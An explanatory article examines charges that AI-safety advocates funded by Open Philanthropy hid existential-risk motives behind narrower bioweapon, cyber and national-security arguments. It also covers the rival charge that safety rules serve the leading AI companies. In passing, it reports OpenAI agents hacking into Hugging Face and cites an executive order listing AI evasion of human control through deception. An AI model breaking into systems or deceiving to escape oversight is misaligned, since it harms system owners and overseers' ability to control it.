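# Backlash when moderated AI safety framing is read as a hidden agenda

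## What moderated framing is and who is accused of it

Some people who work on AI policy in Washington think that AI could end humanity. Many of them have argued for rules on the narrower grounds that AI might help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or arm a hostile state. Moderated framing means arguing for an AI policy on grounds an audience finds credible while saying little about the concern over existential risk that also motivates the speaker. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The alternative, candor, means stating that concern openly from the first contact with an audience. Journalists, rival researchers and investors have accused policy staff in government, the think tanks and foundations behind them, and the leading AI companies of using the narrower grounds as a cover for something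 else. The US administration joined the accusers in 2026.

A hypothetical AI specialist is spending a year as a fellow in a senator's office. Her salary comes from a nonprofit that started with money from a foundation worried about extinction. The senator asks her for a briefing on bioweapons. She tells him that AI models may soon help people with little training make a dangerous pathogen, and that he should back a bill requiring companies to test for this and report what they find. She believes all of this, but she also believes that later systems could escape human control altogether, and she doesn't mention that. In 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that three senators leading on AI legislation each had a fellow of this kind, working on AI or biosecurity.

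Accusers and defenders of such a person often run together four things she might have done.

If she spends the hour on pathogens because the senator asked about pathogens, she has chosen an emphasis. Anyone who briefs anyone does this.

She has left out a motive if she wants the bill partly because she fears that people will lose control of AI, and if the senator would probably weigh her advice differently if he knew that. But she hasn't tried to hide it from him, and she would have told him if he had asked what worried her most.

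Concealing a view requires an action, such as dodging a question about it or deleting a line about extinction from one's public biography before applying for a job.

Falsehood requires a false statement. For example, she might tell the senator that neither she nor the foundation has any view on extinction. She might also overstate a model's uplift, which is the extra ability it gives someone attempting a harmful task compared with the same person using other resources such as the internet. The lie about uplift would mislead the senator about what the model can do, even if he knew everything about her motives.

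Each of these needs different proof. A transcript of the briefing shows what she emphasized. To show omission, an accuser also needs evidence of what she believed at the time, perhaps an old blog post. Concealment requires evidence that she dodged the question or deleted something, and a lie requires evidence that she knew her statement was false. An accuser who has found only the blog post has shown omission, not concealment, even if the headline uses the word "hidden". Defenders point out that all advocates choose an emphasis, but that doesn't answer a complaint about a dodged question.

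Omission is harder to judge. If a nurse lobbies for higher staffing levels without mentioning that she would also like the state to run every hospital, few people would call her dishonest. But if a senator would have given her advice less weight had he known, he has still missed information he could have used.

### Effective altruism, Open Philanthropy and Horizon

The foundation in the example resembles Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Early causes included malaria prevention and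 farm-animal welfare. AI safety became a major cause later, particularly among "longtermists", who give high priority to protecting future generations from catastrophe, as *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) explains. Many adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is one reason the same people so often face suspicions about both ideology and money.

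Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). The couple remain its main source of money. On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, explaining that it now advises many donors. Most of the disputed events happened under the old name. By the time of the change, it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away more than $4 billion for causes including malaria vaccines, cheaper housing and reducing lead in spices. In announcing the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) listed novel bioweapons and "unprecedented risks" from AI among the problems it works on.

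So the funder's interest in these dangers was on its own website, but it is less clear how much an outsider would have learned there. When Open Philanthropy advertised its first technology policy fellowship in 2021, it described managing the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology as a top priority. Someone familiar with the movement would have understood that phrase to include extinction, but a Senate chief of staff might well have thought it meant jobs or privacy. By the test above, this looks like a mild omission, since anyone who asked or searched further could have found the rest.

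That fellowship became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in US government offices and think tanks. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot ran the first round while Open Philanthropy housed the project and contributed almost $3 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks and then look for a host. Horizon covers their salaries for one or two years, and the Horizon Fellowship advertises pay of $78,000 to more than $190,000 for fellows who start in 2027.

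Offices accept the help because they have few experts of their own. As late as October 2026, no House member appeared to have a personal staffer who worked only on AI, as Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is staffing up?*.

Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions, leaves the agenda to fellows and hosts, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. If that is right, a fellow may not share the funder's fears, and an accuser needs separate evidence for what Open Philanthropy believes and what the person in the senator's office believes. Horizon does have ties to the EA movement, whose own website advertises the job in a listing titled *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

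### How a nonprofit can pay for government staff

Press accounts of Horizon usually cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a federal agency borrow an employee from a state or local government, a university or certain nonprofits. One of the nonprofit's principal functions must be to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The borrowing agency certifies that the nonprofit qualifies. The agency, the nonprofit and the employee then sign a written agreement for up to two years, which they can extend by two more. The employee must already have worked for the nonprofit for 90 days. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, according to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. When the agency pays none,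 the employee does government work on the nonprofit's payroll.

Politico and Fortune (2023) both wrote that the Act also covers fellows on Capitol Hill. This seems to be wrong for fellows in a senator's office. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) lists the bodies that can borrow staff. The list includes executive agencies, courts and a few arms of Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but no member's office or committee. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not much like the ones listed.

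The fictional fellow would instead come under the Senate's own rules, which forbid private donations in support of official work but make an exception for fellowships that mainly serve to educate the fellow. She must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Her supervisor must file a public report when she arrives, every quarter and when she leaves, stating who pays her and how much. The rule, in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, requires the report to name the source of the pay but not who funds that source. A form that names Horizon but not Open Philanthropy would seem to satisfy it.

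The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* also bars fellows funded by an outside body from working on issues related to that body's interests, a rule that bears directly on the bioweapons briefing. The committee does not define "interests" there. If the word means a financial stake, a foundation that simply fears extinction has none in a bioweapons bill, and the fellow may give the briefing. If it includes policy goals, the fellow should not give it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, took the stricter view when he spoke to Politico. Staff whom agencies borrow under the 1970 Act face a narrower test, because the federal conflict-of-interest statute that applies to them concerns financial interests, not sincere beliefs about the end of the world.

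Private money also pays for public staff outside AI safety. Senator Chuck Grassley opened a review of the Act's use in early 2023 after Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was funding dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. *Governing by Assignment*, a Stanford study, begins with this episode. GAO, Congress's auditor, has found that OPM lacks complete data on the practice, so nobody can say how common it is.

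### Three framings and the policies they support

The biosecurity framing starts from uplift: a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous whatever one thinks about machines taking over. Advocates have used it to argue for testing before release, for licensing and for limits on open weights. (A model's weights are the numbers that make it work; once a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model and nobody can recall it.)

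The cyber framing concerns models that find and exploit flaws in software. In a recent example, OpenAI revealed that a number of its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About a month earlier, at the end of June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Irwin describes as the only bill that would have forced the company to be open about the attack. Moran also co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, which would require leading AI firms to keep the ability to shut down or throttle their models.

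In the national-security framing, the danger is a rival state, above all China. This framing supports export controls on advanced chips and better protection of models against theft.

Someone who fears extinction has reasons of their own to want nearly all of this.

| Policy | The narrower ground | Why a person who fears extinction would also want it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches | Officials hear early about models that could help with pathogens or break-ins | Officials hear early about models that resist control |
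| Licenses for developing advanced models | Only vetted firms handle weapons-relevant systems | The government gains a point at which it can refuse |
| Limits on open weights | Terrorists cannot download the model | No one can shut down a model once copies are everywhere |
| A working off switch | The firm can halt an attack that uses its model | The firm can halt a model that acts against it |
| Export controls on chips | A rival military gets less computing power | Fewer developers race, with less pressure to skip precautions |

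This overlap makes the suspicion possible. A senator reading a reporting bill cannot tell from its text whether its backers fear anthrax or extinction. Their support for the bill doesn't prove that they fear extinction, because people without that fear want some of the same things. In June 2026, for example, President Trump signed a memo directing agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. Three months later, he said the idea of AI taking over was a hoax.

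The motives sometimes support different policies, and an observer can learn more from those cases. The same memo urged national security agencies to adopt AI faster, which makes sense as a way to compete with China but is hard to square with a fear that the technology is outrunning anyone's control. An advocate who invokes China to slow American development therefore invites more doubt than one who invokes it to secure a data center. Similarly, someone worried only about bioweapons could accept a very powerful open model that knew no useful biology, but someone worried about losing control of AI could not.

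### The charges, the replies and the question

The charge of concealed ideology is that people who believe AI may destroy humanity have placed staff and money around lawmakers and won support for their program by describing it in other terms. The charge of commercial self-interest is that talk of catastrophe benefits the leading AI companies through regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to suit the regulated firms, for example by requiring licenses that smaller rivals cannot afford. Both charges could be true of different people in the same coalition.

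Defenders of moderated framing reply that the narrower dangers are real, that the speakers believed in them, and that everyone in politics leads with the argument a listener can use. Some critics share the speakers' fear of extinction but think they should have stated it from the start, because it would come out anyway and the delay would make it look worse.

These two replies disagree partly about honesty and partly about consequences. Evidence can bear on the second issue, which is whether moderated framing loses more trust once exposed than candor would have lost from the start. Exposure here means that a third party publicizes a motive, belief or funding tie that the speaker had not stressed. If the fellow opens by talking about extinction, the senator may stop listening in the first five minutes. If she keeps to pathogens, she may get her bill, but he may then read about her funder in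 the newspaper. Which choice is worse for her depends on how likely the newspaper story is and how much trust she would lose in each case.

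## The charge that policy staff carry a concealed existential-risk agenda

Politico published Brendan Bordelon's report on the fellows and their funder on 13 October 2023, and most later accusers have built on it. In the strongest form the reporting supports, the charge is that a foundation that fears extinction paid for people who advise lawmakers on AI, and looked for people who shared its priorities. They went to work in offices that had few experts of their own, where their duties could include drafting bills. A lawmaker who took their advice had no easy way to learn that it might rest on a view of the future he would have rejected. This would matter even if nobody lied, because a senator can't allow for a bias he doesn't know about.

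Some of these facts were more hidden than others. The organization concerned had stated some of them plainly on its own website. Others were publicly available, but few people outside the movement would have known where to look or what the words meant. Insiders withheld the rest until a reporter obtained them.

### Politico's report of October 2023

Bordelon found more than a dozen fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid through Horizon. Lazzaro (2023) summarized Bordelon's findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators leading on AI legislation had fellows, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently helped unveil a plan for licensing AI and whose fellow came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

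Lazzaro wrote that the funder was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", but the placements were not covert. Open Philanthropy had published the names, biographies and host offices of its first 15 fellows in 2022, including one who supported the Senate AI Caucus from Senator Martin Heinrich's office. In August 2023 Horizon announced on social media that its new fellows were starting work in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

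Of the 15 people on the 2022 list, ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and only two to Congress. Three of the biographies mention work at an institute that studies existential or long-term risk, while others mention algorithmic fairness, consumer protection or nuclear nonproliferation. This range of backgrounds makes it less likely that the whole group shared a concern about existential risk. It doesn't rule out that concern in any one person, who could have left it out of their biography.

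The main grant was also public. Open Philanthropy's website listed the $2,869,940 it committed to the fellowship in January 2022 under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and biosecurity. But a Senate aide would have needed to know which funder to look up, and the Senate's disclosure form requires only the name of whoever pays the fellow.

Politico's most awkward finding concerned how fellows were selected. Bordelon pointed to an August 2022 fellowship document whose wording about shared interests later disappeared. Similar wording survives on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where it also became milder between 2021 and 2022. In *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2021), the organizers wrote that they would look for "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". In *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy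 Fellowship* (2022), they asked for alignment with the funder's "priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks". They also replaced "longtermist strategy and policy" with "AI and biosecurity strategy and policy".

The organizers were franker still in 2021, when someone asked how the program differed from established fellowships such as TechCongress. They answered, in *AMA The new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, that they especially hoped to find people who shared the funder's "focus on the long-term implications" of a few technologies. On the funder's own site, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* invited people with an interest or expertise in "long-term societal impacts" but did not mention sharing the funder's focus. The organizers had stated this selection rule to the movement, but a congressional office reading the official page would have missed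 it.

This is the best evidence for the charge in Bordelon's report, but it does not prove concealment. Someone may have changed "longtermist" to "global risks" to hide the ideology, or to attract applicants who had never heard the original word. The 2022 call also recommended a lecture series by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which would be odd to leave in if the aim was to hide an interest in existential risk. To prove concealment, an accuser would need to know who removed the line that Politico noticed, and whether the people choosing fellows kept applying it.

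Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to the foundation until they could set up their own legal entity. The foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", he told Politico, in a statement that the Daily Caller News Foundation reprinted. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the project independently from the start. Even if both statements are true, the problem remains, because an independent team can apply a funder's criterion. The August 2022 call was for placements starting in 2023, so some of the fellows in Bordelon's report probably applied under it.

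Whether the criterion worked is a separate question. Zwetsloot gave examples of fellows' work that have little to do with extinction, such as auditing AI tools for equity and studying technology infrastructure in Africa. Some people who do fear extinction have complained that Horizon isn't on their side. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer warned colleagues that Horizon people mostly don't share the concern, and a commenter added that some fellows were actively working against it. These claims are hearsay. One participant relied on a single conversation with one fellow, and others told the writer that their experience had been different. Still, the complaints carry some weight because they come from people with strong reason to notice allies in Senate offices.

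The October report described a proposal for licensing AI developers that a RAND researcher had circulated with a request to keep it "off the public internet". RAND is a large think tank that does much of its work for the US government. Staff and outside experts often share drafts privately, and we can't tell from the request why the researcher made it. Still, it was a deliberate step to keep the proposal from the public, which makes it the clearest case of concealment in the article. But the staff who received the proposal could read exactly what policy the researcher wanted, and someone worried only about bioweapons might also propose licensing.

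David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was among those who raised ethical objections to the arrangement in Politico. Lazzaro noted that many of Bordelon's sources called it a conflict of interest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected to the ideas themselves. He saw a push to make long-term risk "the only thing we should care about", and asked, "what is the basis for these claims?" He summed up the network's message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." (The suspicion in the second half of that sentence, that the frightening talk serves AI companies, is a separate charge.)

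Members of the movement discussed these quotations in *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*. One replied that the community had written at length on every question Venkatasubramanian asked, and that a reporter could have found the answers in a few minutes. Another pointed out that members had written those posts for each other, in jargon, and assumed readers already accepted the premises, which made the answers obscure to outsiders even though they were public.

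Venkatasubramanian's complaint fits badly with the idea of a concealed agenda, because advocates who tell lawmakers to be scared out of their minds are not moderating their message. Much of the network was open about extinction in 2023, and Moskovitz signed a public statement that year calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Politico mainly exposed who was funding the staff, which a listener may not know even when an advocate is candid about her fears.

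Some retellings blurred the difference between the fellows' connections and their aims. Politico, as Lazzaro quotes it, described the fellows as "closely tied" to a network that was pushing Washington toward long-term risks. The Daily Caller News Foundation wrote that the fellows themselves were in those offices to shift policy toward existential risk. Bordelon documented the connections, but a claim about what each fellow was trying to do would need evidence about each of them.

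### RAND and the Biden executive order

Politico's next major report, in December 2023, covered the AI executive order that President Biden had signed on 30 October. Section 4 of the order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. Bordelon reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had worked on that section in particular. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, described these findings in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

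RAND's part in the drafting had been withheld from the public, although Matheny told an internal staff meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action due the following week. But RAND's recommendations had been public for weeks. Cruz observed that a RAND official had made six of them at an open Senate subcommittee hearing on 19 September and that all six appeared in the order, which he offered as proof of undue influence.

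The fear of losing control of AI was also explicit in the order. It defined the models it covered by the dangers they might pose, and it listed the evasion of human control through deception alongside weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to research important topics and share what it finds, as DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reported. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson also described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. In remarks to Politico that Liberty Nation quoted, an AI researcher objected that RAND had turned from technical assistance into an "influence operation" by acting as the "initial recommender for key provisions". The disagreement is about who proposed the reporting requirement. If the White House had already decided on it and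 wanted help with the wording, RAND gave technical assistance. If RAND proposed it, RAND was pressing for a policy, as think tanks often do, and the public had a stronger interest in knowing who funded RAND.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023, largely for work on risks from advanced AI. Matheny was also one of five trustees of the body that oversees Anthropic, and he sat on Horizon's board. These facts were public, and Cruz's footnotes for them cite Open Philanthropy's grant pages, Anthropic's announcement and Horizon's website. Assembling them was a service to readers, because someone who saw only one of those pages would have missed the pattern.

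Cruz then used the pattern to make an argument that Bordelon had not made. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which it has never been, and said the executive order continued a Biden administration campaign to censor social media. Within a year of the first exposure, the alleged hidden motive had changed from preventing extinction to controlling speech. Talking about extinction at every meeting since 2021 would not have given RAND an answer to the new charge.

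The House Science Committee's objection was narrower. On 14 December 2023, the day before Politico published its RAND story online, committee members wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about its new AI Safety Institute and a planned grant to RAND. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that the members, led by the Republican Frank Lucas and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren, wanted to know how the institute would award money and who would oversee it. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) described a wider worry about how research from groups like RAND might shape NIST's work.

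The committee that oversees NIST had to write and ask for details of the plan, so it had not been public in any useful sense. Members of both parties were complaining about procedure, including members who wanted NIST to do the work well. An open competition for the money would have done much more to address their complaint than an advocate's candor about extinction, which would not have resolved it.

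### Funding maps and old forum posts

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, extended the charge from a few organizations to the whole field. Her *Ultimate Guide to "AI Existential Risk" Ecosystem* maps the groups working on existential risk and their funding. Much of that information was public but scattered, because Open Philanthropy posts its grants individually, and few lawmakers would have put it together. A senator who hears the same advice from five institutes may take it as five independent opinions. If one donor funds all five, he should probably count it as fewer. He should still count it as more than one, because donors often pick people who already agree with them, and shared funding doesn't show that anyone gave instructions.

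Weiss-Blatt's evidence about intentions is more damaging. *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, her Techdirt article, collects old posts in which influential members of the movement discussed how openly to talk about existential risk. It draws partly on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who argues that the movement talked to the public about global poverty and to its core members about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2015 that even supporters of AI risk charities agreed "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2011 an influential member, writing under a pseudonym, recommended talking publicly about lives saved and letting "hardcore members" hear about existential risk.

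One of the posts comes close to describing what critics mean by moderated framing. In 2016 Rob Bensinger, who worked in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered what the movement would discuss if it were choosing the best public face. He suggested topics "in between malaria nets and AI", such as biosecurity.

These posts sat on open forums for years, but hardly anyone outside the movement read them. They show that some members considered and recommended leaving out their main concern, which a grant database can't show. But the posts quoted here are about attracting donors and recruits, not about what to tell a senator, and they predate the fellowship. Some people in the movement also objected to the practice. A 2019 guide for members advised them to mention a range of causes early, because newcomers drawn in by poverty relief might otherwise feel misled.

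Weiss-Blatt concludes that the founders planned from the start to mislead people. Her quotations support a weaker claim, that several prominent members thought quietness was good marketing and some others felt uneasy about it. Even this claim hurts the fellows in Washington, because anyone who has read the phrase "kind of quiet" will find it harder to believe that a briefing on pathogens has no other purpose.

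### The Washington Examiner's reports

In 2025, the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, took up the story in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, which counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023 alone. The reporter also found two fellows whose work involved export controls on chips, which many effective altruists support, and noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before he introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign buyers.

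The two fellows' work on export controls was public, since the Examiner found it in profiles that Horizon had published. Banks's office didn't answer when asked whether its fellow had any part in the bill, so that remains unknown. Support for export controls also reveals little about anyone's motives, because national security conservatives wanted them too.

Horizon repeated that it takes no policy positions. It also said it doesn't screen applicants for ideological alignment, which differs from what the organizers wrote in 2021 and 2022. Horizon may have changed the rule when it became independent. A person close to the institute told the Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views, and the Examiner noted that some had published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI.

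In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on records it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Its article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* described how Matheny, while serving in the Biden White House, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost its entire budget. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on chip exports to China.

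Buchanan's White House job was no secret, but the terms of his hiring came out only through the records request. Those terms weaken the story, because although Georgetown kept paying his salary, the federal government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his government work, which isn't the case for a fellow whose salary comes from Horizon. Buchanan said he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and that he "answered only to President Biden" and his senior aides. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner conceded that his ties to the center didn't mean its donors dictated his views.

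The remaining evidence shows a network of people who knew and hired one another, and one donor funded much of it. A newspaper can reasonably report that, but it adds little evidence of a concealed belief about extinction, because nothing in the records concerns what Buchanan believed or whom he failed to tell.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Many critics of the network cared less about who paid the fellows than about what lawmakers would neglect. They argued that the time Congress spent on extinction would leave less for biased software, surveillance and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first would draw money and legislative attention away from existing ones. If she was right, an adviser's undisclosed priorities would harm the public even when the advice was accurate.

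Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Each participant saw news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

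This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't displace other worries, at least in the short run. It is weaker evidence about Congress, because a senator's only AI specialist can't work on two bills as easily as a voter can worry about two problems, and reading a few headlines is different from receiving years of briefings. The evidence from late 2023 is mixed. Biden's order dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models, and two days after he signed it ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned present harms. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit that same week, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects connected with existential risk.

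Some of the same donors also fund journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* (2025) looked at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and NBC News and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy is its largest donor. The program grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. The Examiner charged that these reporters amplify their funders' concerns about AI.

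Tarbell names its major donors, so the funding was public, although readers of a given article might not know about it. When its fellow at NBC News wrote about OpenAI's legal tactics against critics, including the Future of Life Institute, NBC disclosed that the institute helps fund Tarbell. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, told the Examiner that donors have no editorial control and that fellows and newsrooms have "complete autonomy". The Examiner reported no case of a donor interfering with a story.

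In its review of the fellows' articles, the Examiner found stories about chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, and about deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy that data centers use. It counted these subjects as signs of the donors' influence. The pattern is awkward for the crowding-out argument, because Politico's critics had feared that this money would draw attention away from the same subjects.

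## The charge that safety rules are meant to protect the leading AI companies

Venkatasubramanian summed up the network's message as "only I can help you", suggesting commercial gain through regulatory capture as a simpler motive than fear of extinction. The leading companies can gain this way even if the people who frighten lawmakers believe what they say. This charge is harder to answer than the charge of concealed ideology because it doesn't depend on proving that anyone lied.

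### How a rule can protect the firms it regulates

The economist Bruce Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, hoping to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and some worried that he would get rid of them. He explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983 while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays had two groups of supporters. Baptists lobbied for them on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the laws because they made more money when their legal competitors were closed.

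A rule favors large firms when most of the cost of complying is fixed. For example, a law might require every AI developer to hire auditors and write safety reports, which would cost each developer $4 million a year regardless of its size.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Cost with no exemption | $4 million (0.04% of revenue) | $4 million (20% of revenue) |
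| Cost if firms under $500 million are exempt | $4 million (0.04% of revenue) | Nothing |

Without an exemption, the small developer might have to close. If it would otherwise have grown and taken 1% of the large developer's revenue, the large developer has spent $4 million to keep $100 million a year, so it has a financial reason to lobby for the law. With the exemption, the large developer spends the same $4 million and the small developer stays in business.

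Licensing can be a higher barrier, because a firm without a license can't operate. A new applicant has to wait while officials test its model, and licensed firms keep selling in the meantime. Those firms may also have helped design the tests.

### Andreessen's and Ng's versions

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in technology startups, applied Yandle's model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who think AI threatens humanity, and he says "they really mean it." His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI vendors, protected from competition from startups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right about the danger.

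Andreessen's example is banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, and by 2023 the same banks were much larger. That is suggestive, but banks can grow for many reasons, and he did not show that they would have grown less without the law.

Andreessen also wrote that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to promote alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave for this claim and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. Payment is a poor test of whether someone is right, and Andreessen isn't wrong just because his own firm stands to gain if its startups face few rules.

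Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made a narrower accusation in October 2023. In remarks reported by Business Insider, he said that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were creating fear of human extinction. He called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" but said he supported "thoughtful regulation", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Ng's claim needs more proof than Andreessen's. Andreessen could be right if the companies merely benefit from other people's fears, but Ng would need evidence that they spread the fear with the intention of benefiting from it.

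### Financial ties between Open Philanthropy and the companies

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described ties between AI safety advocates and the companies that might profit from safety rules. In 2016, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, a senior Open Philanthropy official working on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was once the roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

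Levine, the foundation's spokesman, answered that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. If he keeps that promise, he has little to gain personally from rules that favor the company. But his foundations would have more to give away if Anthropic did well, and this matters more now that the company has grown. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Friendship and marriage can also affect judgment, even when no money is involved.

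Levine also denied that the companies would benefit from the rules. He told Politico that regulating frontier models, the most advanced ones, would create costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources" and give an advantage to startups building less dangerous systems. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, replied that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, which would entrench them further. Venkatasubramanian thought that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leaders an advantage.

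Levine and Raji were partly talking about different firms. Levine was right about a startup that builds small models and never reaches the threshold, but Raji was thinking of one that hopes to become the next Anthropic. An exemption for small firms would stop helping that startup just as it began to threaten the leading companies. Those companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

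### The October 2025 dispute between David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the text of a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He said he was "deeply afraid", compared current AI systems to "a real and mysterious creature", and warned that they were beginning to help build their successors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", responded on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported both remarks.

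A suspicious reader can find some strategy in the essay. Clark observed that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". But he wanted people to demand disclosure from companies like his own: data on jobs, monitoring for harm to users' mental health, and details about misaligned systems. None of this seems likely to keep a startup out of the market.

Clark had also said that it was "time to be clear about what I think". He was being candid about his fears, but Sacks treated the fear itself as the tactic. If Clark had spoken only about cyberattacks, he might have avoided this attack, though critics could then have accused him of hiding what he believed.

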